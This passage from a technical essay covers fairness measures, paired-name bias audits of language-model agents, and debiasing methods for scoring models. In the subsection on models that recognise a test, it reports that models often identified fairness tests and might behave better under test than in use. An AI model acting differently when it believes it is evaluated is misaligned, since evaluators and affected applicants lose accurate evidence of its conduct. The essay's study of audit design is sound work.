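If $u$ and $v$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be too, unless prediction is perfect ($v=0$ and $u=1$). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These limits don't depend on software, so they also apply to a human who scores people.

Equal flag rates also conflict with equal error rates. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), both can hold only if base rates are equal or the agent flags at random.

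### What the proofs leave open

The proofs rule out perfect equality on every measure, but an agent that is far from equal can improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the result when it likens the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Suppose the agent in the example started with worse predictions for B, so that 85% of its flags there were wrong. It would flag 13.3% of B, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. Better data on B that cut the false discovery rate to 75% would narrow the gaps in flag rates, false positive rates and false discovery rates, and the agent would catch as much fraud as before.

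Some experiments support this. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted models' outputs to improve three supposedly incompatible measures at once, with little loss of performance. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that reducing false positives need not mean missing more offenders.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how far a system can satisfy three measures at once if its operator tolerates small gaps between groups. The measures were false positives, missed cases and the reliability of flags. With a tolerance of five percentage points on each, they found many combinations that met all three limits when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met similar limits. In Taiwanese loan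 data, where 24% of men and 21% of women defaulted, they found such a selection for every list size they tried. They found none in results from a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

The search used the known outcomes, so it proves that fair selections exist, but not that a model could find them in advance. A five-point tolerance is also far too loose for rare events. It would allow false positive rates of 3.1% and 6.25%, even though one is about twice the other. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses ratios for this reason, but ratios don't show how many people are harmed. If greater accuracy halved the agent's false discovery odds in both groups, it would wrongly flag half as many people, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same.

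### Error rates or calibration

The argument for equal error rates concerns people who have done nothing wrong. If two honest claimants have behaved alike, it seems unfair for one to face twice the risk of investigation because of what others in her group do. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can affect sentencing under a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the gap between maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates and a range of zero to 12 months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend.

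The best objection is that a false positive rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the agent treats them. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine prosecutors who start arresting Black people for minor drug offences. The new defendants are low-risk, so courts release them before trial. The policy harms Black people, but the false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the group now includes more people who will not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel also equalised false positive rates in the COMPAS data by deliberately making the predictions for Black defendants worse, until they were barely better than chance.

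Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, adds that if scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equal false positive rates require a different threshold for each group. The agent would then have to flag one person and clear another who poses the same risk.

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates are a reason to suspect biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, but are not unfair in themselves. Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The argument seems right, so even an operator who refuses to equalise false positive rates should measure them and explain any gap.

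The strongest argument for calibration comes from Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. In Hedden's example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 coins marked 0.75 and eight marked 0.125. Room B has ten marked 0.6 and ten marked 0.4. Ten coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal, but the false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, and the false discovery rate is 25% in A and 40% in B. These rates differ even though nobody has treated either room unfairly. Of eleven proposed criteria, only calibration must hold in such cases, and Hedden concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness.

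But race, unlike the room in Hedden's example, affects what happens to people and what the data records about them. Hedden accepts this and allows that violating the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that morally different kinds of prediction call for different criteria.

An operator can also easily discriminate while using calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still turn away nearly all Black applicants, including creditworthy ones, if they live in postcodes where defaults are common. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather have the operator estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, set by weighing the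 benefits and harms of the decision. For example, if preventing a crime is worth four times the harm of detaining someone, the operator would detain people whose risk is above 25%. This approach depends on accurate outcome data and on errors doing about the same harm to everyone.

### Changing only the group

Counterfactual measures avoid the dispute over base rates, since they compare each case with a version of itself in which only the protected trait, and whatever depends on it, is different. The simplest version, which swaps a name or a recorded sex, can miss proxies. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Drivers of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer's model never sees race, changing the race on the form doesn't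 change the price, so the model passes the test even though it overcharges those drivers.

Kusner and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from membership, including the car they drive, had changed too. To apply it, the operator needs a causal model of how group membership shapes a person's life, and nobody can fully verify such a model.

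In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the definition rests on a mistaken view of what a group is. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal model treats sex as one trait and choice of department as a separate effect of it. They argue that many such "effects" are part of what being a woman means socially, so one cannot change sex while holding them fixed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about race and gender.

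Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the criticism to most interpretations of tests that send employers matched applications. But a name swap still shows whether the agent reacts to the name. If it does, the applicant has a complaint, whichever theory of sex or race is correct.

### Base rates from doubtful labels

Every measure that counts errors depends on accurate records of what happened. In the earlier example of skewed enforcement, 2% of each group committed fraud, but the records showed 0.1% in one and 0.3% in the other. Putting the recorded rates into the formula would show an unavoidable conflict where none exists. Chouldechova acknowledges the same weakness in the COMPAS data, which records rearrests rather than offences. American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no recorded rearrest did reoffend.

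The Amsterdam rates imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications in the data were labeled "investigation-worthy". Those labels came from past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports notes that caseworkers may have wrongly applied them to non-Dutch people more often. Some of the 13-point difference could therefore be due to incorrect labels.

Making the records look equal does not remove unequal treatment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes less open to biased recording, such as arrests for violence rather than for minor drug use. An operator who distrusts the records can still use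 flag rates and counterfactual tests, which need no outcome labels.

### Intersections and small groups

An agent can treat the sexes equally and the races equally overall, and still treat Black women badly. Suppose there are 100 honest people in each of four groups, and the agent wrongly flags ten Black women, ten white men, two Black men and two white women. The false positive rate is 6% for each sex and 6% for each race, but a Black woman is five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a white woman.

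Calibration can fail in a similar way. COMPAS scores were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. But Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Bell and colleagues point out that base rates usually differ more between intersectional groups than between broad groups, so the measures conflict more.

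Checking every intersection soon leaves groups too small to measure reliably. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups. If one of them has 50 honest members and a true false positive rate of 3.1%, there is about a 20% chance that the agent will flag none of them and about a 7% chance that it will flag four or more, for an apparent rate of at least 8%.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a standard statistical test for large groups and a Bayesian one for very small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a disparity that chance cannot plausibly explain. If the confidence interval runs from two to nine points, the disparity counts as two, and if the interval includes zero, it counts as zero. This reduces false alarms, but a tiny group will usually score zero even if the agent treats it very badly. Operators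 should report such groups as untested and pool several months of cases if they can.

Testing more measures and more groups cannot rule out unequal treatment. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that an agent can pass any finite list of such tests while the groups still differ in ways the list does not cover.

### Choosing by the harm of each error

A common rule starts with whether the decision hurts or helps. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, recommends comparing false positive and false discovery rates if the action is punitive, and rates of missed cases if it is assistive. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same rule to language models. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) warns against following such rules mechanically. A lender who wants to widen access to credit may end up equalising approval rates, which can hurt the very people it meant to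 help if they cannot repay. A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what each kind of error does to the person, and who else pays for it.
2. Choose the rate that describes the risk to the people who suffer the worse error.
3. Find out where the outcome labels came from. If they are doubtful, rely on selection rates and counterfactual tests until a random sample supplies better labels.
4. Fix the groups, the intersections and the largest acceptable disparity, and decide whether to express it as a ratio or a difference.
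5. Set a limit on the errors themselves, so that the agent cannot pass by treating everyone badly.

Suppose the fraud flag in the example delays a payment and triggers an investigation. Because a false flag harms an honest claimant, while missed fraud costs the public money, the main measure should be the false positive rate, compared as a ratio because fraud is rare. At 6.25% against 3.1%, the ratio is 2.04. The second measure is the false discovery rate. It is 75% in both groups, so less reliable flags on B do not explain the gap. Either B commits twice as much fraud or the labels are wrong, and checking a random sample from each group would show which. The operator should also ask whether 75% is acceptable for either group. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) argues that when the outcome is rare, as serious violence is, no choice of fairness measure makes flags reliable.

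With a job shortlist, the harms are reversed, and the person with the strongest complaint is a qualified applicant whom the agent passes over. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, of whom 200 men and 100 women are qualified. The agent shortlists 24 men, 20 of them qualified, and six women, five of them qualified. The list is equally reliable for both sexes, since five in six of the shortlisted applicants of each sex are qualified. But the agent shortlists 10% of the qualified men and only 5% of the qualified women.

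If a programme finds 10% of the qualified people in one group and 5% in another, the first group's rate is twice the second's. Comparing the shares missed, 90% and 95%, makes the same gap look trivial. For this reason, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, recommend comparing the share found when places are scarce. The share of qualified people among those left off the list is also unhelpful. *Case Study* (2020), on a small social service programme, notes that this figure stays close to each group's base rate whatever the model does.

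Because the employer does not know which rejected applicants were qualified, it should start with selection rates, which are 4% for men and 1.5% for women. It can also resubmit applications with the names changed. To estimate the measure it wants, it needs assessors to grade a random sample of all 1,000 applications without seeing the applicants' sex or the agent's verdict.

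## Testing an agent before it decides real cases

In a paired-profile audit, the evaluator gives the agent cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. Like other counterfactual tests, this audit requires no outcome labels.

Testing for bias by changing names suits language models because they process names in the text. A scoring model that never receives a name passes this test automatically. Its evaluator has to change other inputs, as Lighthouse Reports did with gender in Rotterdam's model, and compare error rates by group on past cases kept out of the training data.

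### Origins of the method

Economists first used paired profiles to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) credits the design to Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and published the results in 2004. The callback rate was 6.5% for CVs with distinctively Black names and about 3.2 percentage points, or 50%, higher for those with distinctively white names.

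Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied the idea to a language model across a wide range of decisions. Working at Anthropic, they used a model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about matters such as loans, parole and job offers, in which "yes" was always good for the person concerned. Nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 versions, which they put to Claude 2.0. For each group $g$, they compared the probability $p_g$ of a yes with the probability $p_0$ for a white man of 60:

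$$\text{discrimination score}=\ln\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A score of +1 raises a 50% chance of a yes to 73%. The logarithms matter when nearly everyone gets a yes, because there is little room for a gap in percentage points. If the comparison group is at 95%, no other group can be more than five points ahead, however strongly the model favours it.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and was harsher on people over 60. When names replaced explicit statements of race and gender, the effects shrank, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Newer models have replaced Claude 2.0, so these results are out of date, but later audits still use the same test design.

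### Building the cases

An audit starts with base profiles that don't reveal the person's demographic group. For AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues prepared 24 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 emergency triage cases, in which the agent decides whether a patient needs urgent attention. The profiles leave out names, pronouns, ages and locations, as well as any employer or school that hints at a group.

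Many of the profiles should be borderline, because the applicant's name can't affect a clear-cut decision. Claude Haiku, the main model in the study, advanced 99.3% of the clearly strong job candidates, 0.2% of the clearly weak ones and 50.7% of the borderline ones. But it approved 93.8% of the borderline loans, so a bias in approvals would have been hard to see.

The names must signal the group reliably. Ten people rated the AgentFairBench names and correctly identified the intended race of every one. But names also suggest social class, and two language models classified the Hispanic names as belonging to foreign-born people in 70% and 100% of ratings. A gap for those names could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration. Using several names per group at least keeps a reaction to one odd name from being mistaken for a reaction to the group.

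Every name then has to appear on every profile. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did this in its main test, with 40 names on each of 36 AgentFairBench profiles. In a side test of reworded instructions, however, the schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. One new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

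### Measuring the noise floor

Language models can score the same case differently each time, so a gap between the scores for two names may not be evidence of bias. The noise floor is how much scores differ when the evaluator reruns a case with nothing changed. In Morla and colleagues' tests, Haiku repeated its earlier score on only 34.8% of identical requests. Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers sent the same request three times to a model with this setting, they got two different decisions.

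It is easy to compare the gap with the wrong noise floor. An earlier draft of the AgentFairBench paper took the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores and divided it by the difference between two runs of the same case. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like substantial bias. But six random numbers spread further apart than two. If $F(x)$ is the chance that a score falls at or below $x$, the expected spread of $k$ scores is

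$$E[R_k]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-F(x)^k-(1-F(x))^k\right]dx$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that $x$ lies between the lowest and highest score, since it leaves out the cases where all $k$ scores fall on the same side of $x$. Adding up that chance over every $x$ gives the expected spread. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of four points, two runs differ by 4.5 points on average, while six scores span 10.1 points. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 2.25 even if names have no effect, so almost all of the apparent bias was an artefact.

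The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model approves 10% of cases at random, two runs of the same case disagree 18% of the time, but six runs, each with a different name, include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

The remedy is to compare six groups with six noisy repeats. This correction reduced the number of AgentFairBench results above the noise floor from 32 of 40 to ten. Most of those ten came from a model that barely varied between runs, so its noise floor was close to zero and the ratio was unreliable.

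A small but consistent bias can exist even when scores vary no more than they would from noise alone. To look for one, Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and recalculated the groups' average scores after each shuffle. If names have no effect, the real labels are equivalent to a random shuffle, so a gap between averages that only 1% of shuffles match is unlikely to be due to chance.

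### Proving that the audit can find bias

An audit may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. Evaluators can test for this by planting a disparity of known size and seeing whether the audit recovers it. Morla and colleagues did so with a simulated model that subtracted 25 points from the scores of Black women. Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller gaps, measured in standard deviations, in triage rankings.

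| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The test could not distinguish the two smallest gaps from zero, so an agent could pass it and still have a bias of that size.

More profiles and repeats make an audit more sensitive. According to simulations by Morla and colleagues, an audit with 24 profiles and two runs of each would detect a penalty of 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise 98% of the time, but a penalty of 0.5 times the standard deviation only 66% of the time. They recommend 36 profiles with three runs of each, or 648 requests for six groups. Cost is no obstacle, since 1,080 requests to Haiku cost about $2.20 in August 2026.

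Large audits also produce false alarms. If an evaluator makes 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, an unbiased agent has an 84% chance of failing at least one. Evaluators should therefore fix the comparisons in advance and correct for their number. Both teams used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th of 36 with a threshold of $0.05 \times i/36$. Every result up to the last p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding. If only one gap is real, its p-value must be below about 0.0014.

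### AgentFairBench's results

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The names signalled white, Black and Hispanic men and women. The simplest prompt asked for an immediate decision, and others added reasoning, a simulated debate or the option to request more information. A control prompt was as long as the reasoning prompt but did not ask for reasoning.

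The paper describes these conditions as increasing in agency, but each one is a single model call that executes no tools. The results therefore can't show whether bias builds up as an agent searches, reads and acts.

Of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, four showed a consistent ordering of the groups after correction, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. Two more hiring results narrowly missed significance. One again put white men last, and the other put Black men last with a gap of 4.5 points, the widest in the study. Lending and triage showed no consistent ordering, and the gaps did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate.

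Small gaps in scores can still affect decisions. When Sonnet had to decide immediately, it advanced 50.0% of white men and 64.6% of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. That fails the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact. But the difference is seven decisions out of 48, and no other combination had a ratio below 0.80. The direction of the effect is worth testing again, but the evidence is too limited to say that these models disfavour white men in general.

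### Rating, deciding and ranking

An agent can show different biases when it rates cases one at a time than when it ranks them together. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and also slightly favoured Hispanic and Asian claimants. When they ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white claimants, and there was no clear gap for Black claimants.

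Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two open (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three closed (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applications with ties allowed. The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each domain and format, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

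The strength of this result varies by format. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half of Lukk's figure. The 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092 just excludes zero, so a small advantage may well exist. The original sample was too small to support a conclusion about rankings, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of four job applications. The larger sample ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, a penalty as large as the one in Lukk's rankings could still have gone undetected.

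They also reran Lukk's appeals on their own five models. Both gaps were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may depend on something in the charity appeals, or on the ban on ties in earlier ranking tests.

The estimated effect of a candidate's place in the list was larger than the apparent effect of the name. The first application gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest gap between groups, but these estimates are too imprecise to say for certain which effect is larger. Position can also create differences between groups if an employer lists candidates alphabetically, which favors groups whose surnames tend to come early. Shuffling the list for every request prevents this in live use as well as in tests.

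### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is in a bias test, it may behave better than it would in use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests from earlier sessions in a new session and asked what each request was for. Some requests contained the same application four times under names of different races. The models always chose a fairness test when given a list of purposes, and without a list they described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

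The models also ranked the four applications equal every time, whether the names came from different groups or all came from one group and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They called both kinds of request fairness tests equally often. The models may therefore have given equal ranks only because the applications were otherwise identical, not to hide a preference. Either way, an audit built like this doesn't show how the model would rank real candidates.

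Lukk observed something similar when models had to divide $10,000 among claimants. When only race differed, the median model split the money equally every time. When the claimants' stories differed too, it split the money equally in 2% of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of this rise could be noise, because Lukk averaged the absolute gaps, so random gaps in opposite directions didn't cancel out. Still, the result is reason enough not to rely on transparent tests.

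To disguise the comparison between races, Vohra and Ravikiran put four applications of different quality in each request. Across all requests, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. In their own words, the models then described only 2% of the requests as bias tests.

When the models chose from a list of purposes, they picked the fairness test for 70% of these requests. But they also picked it for 74% of similar requests in which all the names came from one group, so the list itself probably suggested the answer. An open question is the better check. No model described the requests containing a single application as bias tests unprompted, so sending one application per request may be enough to disguise the test.

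### Why other audits find bias

Some of the disagreement between audits comes from the age of the models, so an audit of a 2023 model is poor evidence about a current one. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of CVs that differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. That is more than the 1.6-point gap Kline and colleagues found in their experiment on human employers after adjusting for employer and occupation. The 13 later models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men.

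The number and difficulty of the cases also affect what a test can detect. Seven of the nine significant gaps in favour of Black applicants were about one point or less. Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 real job adverts, while Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 job applications. If a model always accepts seven of the 12 and always rejects the other five, changing the applicant's name will not change any decision. Both studies tested Qwen3.5. It favoured Black applicants by 1.04 points in the first, and its rating gap in the second was in the same direction but not significant, so the two results are compatible.

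The same model can also show opposite biases on different tasks. Lukk describes a 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues, in which two models preferred women when choosing among job candidates but offered them lower salaries than equally qualified men.

How a test signals group membership may matter most of all. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models with names and with dialect. On average, the models judged people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with white names. But they judged people who introduced themselves in African American Vernacular English hireable 30.5 points less often than people who used standard American English, and all 19 models penalized the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid, and even overcorrect, the bias that auditors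 can easily spot, but have left less visible forms alone. The study did not test that explanation.

A name audit changes only the applicant's name, but a dialect audit changes the wording of the text, so an employer might argue that a cover letter in standard English shows a skill the job requires. Törnberg replies that the dialect follows consistent rules, so using it is not evidence of poor education. The employer's argument is somewhat convincing for a copywriter's job but barely convincing for a warehouse worker's. For either job, an agent that reads what applicants write could have a dialect bias that a name audit won't reveal.

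Two other studies support the finding on dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared standard German with seven regional dialects. Every model it tested made decisions that disadvantaged dialect speakers, and naming the dialect made the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of tweets with the same meaning. Three models rated the African American versions lower on traits such as intelligence, and the gap grew when a model saw both versions together. Applications that differ only in the name end in a tie, but two dialects give the model a visible difference to judge. The tweet study measured ratings of character, which may not translate directly into decisions.

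Names also reveal little about age. Tests that state or imply a person's age have found a penalty for older people, as Tamkin's did for Claude 2.0 and Bone's did for all ten post-trained models. Asking a model for its opinions is no substitute for such a test, because its stated views may not match its decisions. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed with statements about older and younger workers, and all ten favoured the older workers. These were not the same models as Bone's, however, so the two results are not directly comparable.

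Religion has received less attention. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed a test of anti-Muslim bias in hiring, lending, content moderation and refugee claims. They change a single phrase in a case file to make the person Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular, and in some other prompts they add recent news about conflict. They report worse outcomes for Muslims in every task, but the results are not yet evidence, because they describe their numbers as placeholders and their charts as illustrative until someone replicates the experiment. Their main measure also averages the size of each gap regardless of direction, so noise alone would produce a gap. The design is still useful to an evaluator who adds a noise floor.

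### What a pass certifies

A pass applies only to the model version, prompt, question format and group signals tested, and only to gaps large enough for the test to detect. Morla and colleagues consider a pass on their benchmark necessary but not sufficient, and warn against citing it as clearance to launch. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that a good result on their questions would not justify using a model for high-stakes decisions.

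A paired-profile audit mainly detects disparate treatment and can miss disparate impact completely. For example, an agent that rejects everyone with a two-year employment gap will turn away far more mothers than fathers, but it passes the audit because both versions of each test profile have the same work history. Test profiles also aren't a representative sample of applicants, so the share an agent accepts does not predict its selection rates in use, which only monitoring of live outcomes can measure.

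### A checklist before launch

1. Write down the groups, comparisons, question formats and largest acceptable gap before collecting any data.
2. Prepare at least 36 base profiles for each type of decision. Run them without names first, and replace some if the agent accepts or rejects nearly all of them.
3. Put every name on every profile. Use several names per group, and add other signals that real cases contain, such as dialect, graduation year or religious volunteering.
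4. Run each version at least three times, and compare the gap between groups with the spread of the same number of unchanged runs.
5. Plant a disparity as small as the largest acceptable gap. If the audit misses it, add profiles or runs.
6. Use the question format of the live system. If the agent ranks candidates, shuffle their order and vary their quality so that the test is less obvious.
7. Test the whole workflow in a copy of the live system, with its real prompts, tools and document formats. Change the name everywhere it occurs, including email addresses, references and file names. Load matching fictitious records into the databases the agent searches, so that each version of a person has the same history. Realistic detail matters because, for example, anti-bias instructions that work in a bare prompt can fail once the prompt contains more context.
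8. Record the steps as well as the verdict. An agent may approve two groups equally often but demand extra documents from one of them. If several agents confer, test them together.
9. Report the smallest gap that the audit could have detected, and list the groups and signals it did not cover.
10. Repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt or tools change. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so use a dated version where one exists and rerun a small set of cases regularly where it doesn't.

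## Debiasing a scoring model

When a test shows that a scoring model treats groups unequally, its developers can adjust the training data, change the training objective, or keep the trained model and adjust its thresholds.

### Before training: reweighting the data

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others. In the standard method, which Kamiran and Calders devised, a case from group $g$ with label $y$ gets the weight

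$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

The numerator is the share of cases that would have that group and label if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. Suppose the training data cover 800 people in group A, 80 of whom committed fraud, and 200 people in group B, 40 of whom did.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fraudulent | 80 | 0.8 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.20 | 96 |
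| A, honest | 720 | 0.8 × 0.88 / 0.72 = 0.98 | 704 |
| B, fraudulent | 40 | 0.2 × 0.12 / 0.04 = 0.60 | 24 |
| B, honest | 160 | 0.2 × 0.88 / 0.16 = 1.10 | 176 |

The fraud rate was 10% in A and 20% in B, but the weighted rate is 12% in both. Membership of B is therefore no longer a sign of fraud in the data used to train the model.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain how this changes the scores. In a logistic regression (a simple model that adds up the effects of its inputs) with the group among its inputs, reweighting shifts the log-odds of every member of group $g$ by

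$$\ln\frac{P(y{=}1)}{1-P(y{=}1)}-\ln\frac{P(y{=}1\mid g)}{1-P(y{=}1\mid g)}$$

In the example, this multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.55 for everyone in B and by 1.23 for everyone in A. A score of 50% becomes 35% in B and 55% in A. Scores change more in B, the smaller group, because A largely determines the overall rate.

Lowering B's scores brings them closer to the truth if B's 20% comes from skewed enforcement, but if the 20% is accurate, the model now underestimates B and overestimates A. Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect of reweighting accurate labels in 3,000 rounds of simulation. When a minority had the higher base rate (13.5% against 10%), the share of its true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing of the gap between the groups. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so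 an operator who checked only accuracy would not notice the extra missed cases.

They had medicine in mind, where a missed case is a patient who goes without care. In fraud detection, honest members of the group with the lower rate lose out. When the minority had the lower rate in the simulation, reweighting raised its flag rate from 4.7% to 6.4%, and judging by the error rates, more than half of the extra flags were wrong.

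### During training: a penalty or a limit

Training normally minimises a loss $L$, which measures the errors of a model $h$. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) sets out two ways to include fairness:

$$\min_h L(h)\ \text{ subject to }\ \Delta(h)\le\tau \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_h\,[\,L(h)+\lambda\,\Omega(h)\,]$$

Developers can set a limit $\tau$ on the gap $\Delta$ between groups, such as two percentage points in false positive rates. Alternatively, they can add a measure of unfairness $\Omega$ to the loss, choose its weight $\lambda$, and find out after training how large a gap remains.

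One difficulty is that a false positive rate changes in jumps. A slightly lower score either clears a person or changes nothing, so the training algorithm can't tell which small adjustments would help. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, solve this for boosted decision trees, the type of model that Rotterdam used. For each honest person, they replace the yes-or-no flag with $\ln(1+e^{f(x)})$, where $f(x)$ is the person's predicted log-odds of fraud. This quantity falls smoothly as the score falls. Each round of training then has two steps:

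1. Add a tree that reduces the prediction errors plus the current penalties for unequal treatment.
2. Measure the real false positive rates, and raise the penalty wherever the gap exceeds the limit.

The penalties keep growing until the trees respond to them, so developers can specify the gap they will accept instead of guessing at $\lambda$.

When the only fairness requirement is a limit on the gap in approval rates, a model can meet it by approving fewer people in every group. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) describes one setting in which an ordinary model approved 72% of group A and 34% of group B. Training for equal approval rates cut these figures to 33% and 29%, and accuracy for A fell from 81% to 50%. Automatic reweighting cut approval rates only to 64% and 33%, and accuracy fell by about two points in each group. The data were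 simulated, so the size of these losses may not carry over to real applicants.

### After training: separate thresholds

Suppose a threshold of 0.70 flags 3% of honest people in group A and 6% in group B. The operator can raise B's threshold, perhaps to 0.80, so that it also flags 3%. This requires no retraining and works with any model that produces scores. However, raising the threshold misses more fraud in group B and treats people with the same score differently depending on their group, which the law may forbid.

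The thresholds equalise the rates exactly on the cases used to set them, but new cases can differ.

| Method | Protected attribute in training | Protected attribute at each live decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Needed | Not needed |
| Penalty or limit | Needed | Not needed |
| Separate thresholds | Not needed, except on the cases used to set the thresholds | Needed |

A city may be able to look up nationality for a bias study but not when it handles an application. Such a city can therefore reweight or constrain its model, but can't use separate thresholds. However, the formula for the shift in log-odds no longer applies if the model doesn't receive the group as an input. The weights then act only through inputs that correlate with the group, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects are harder to predict.

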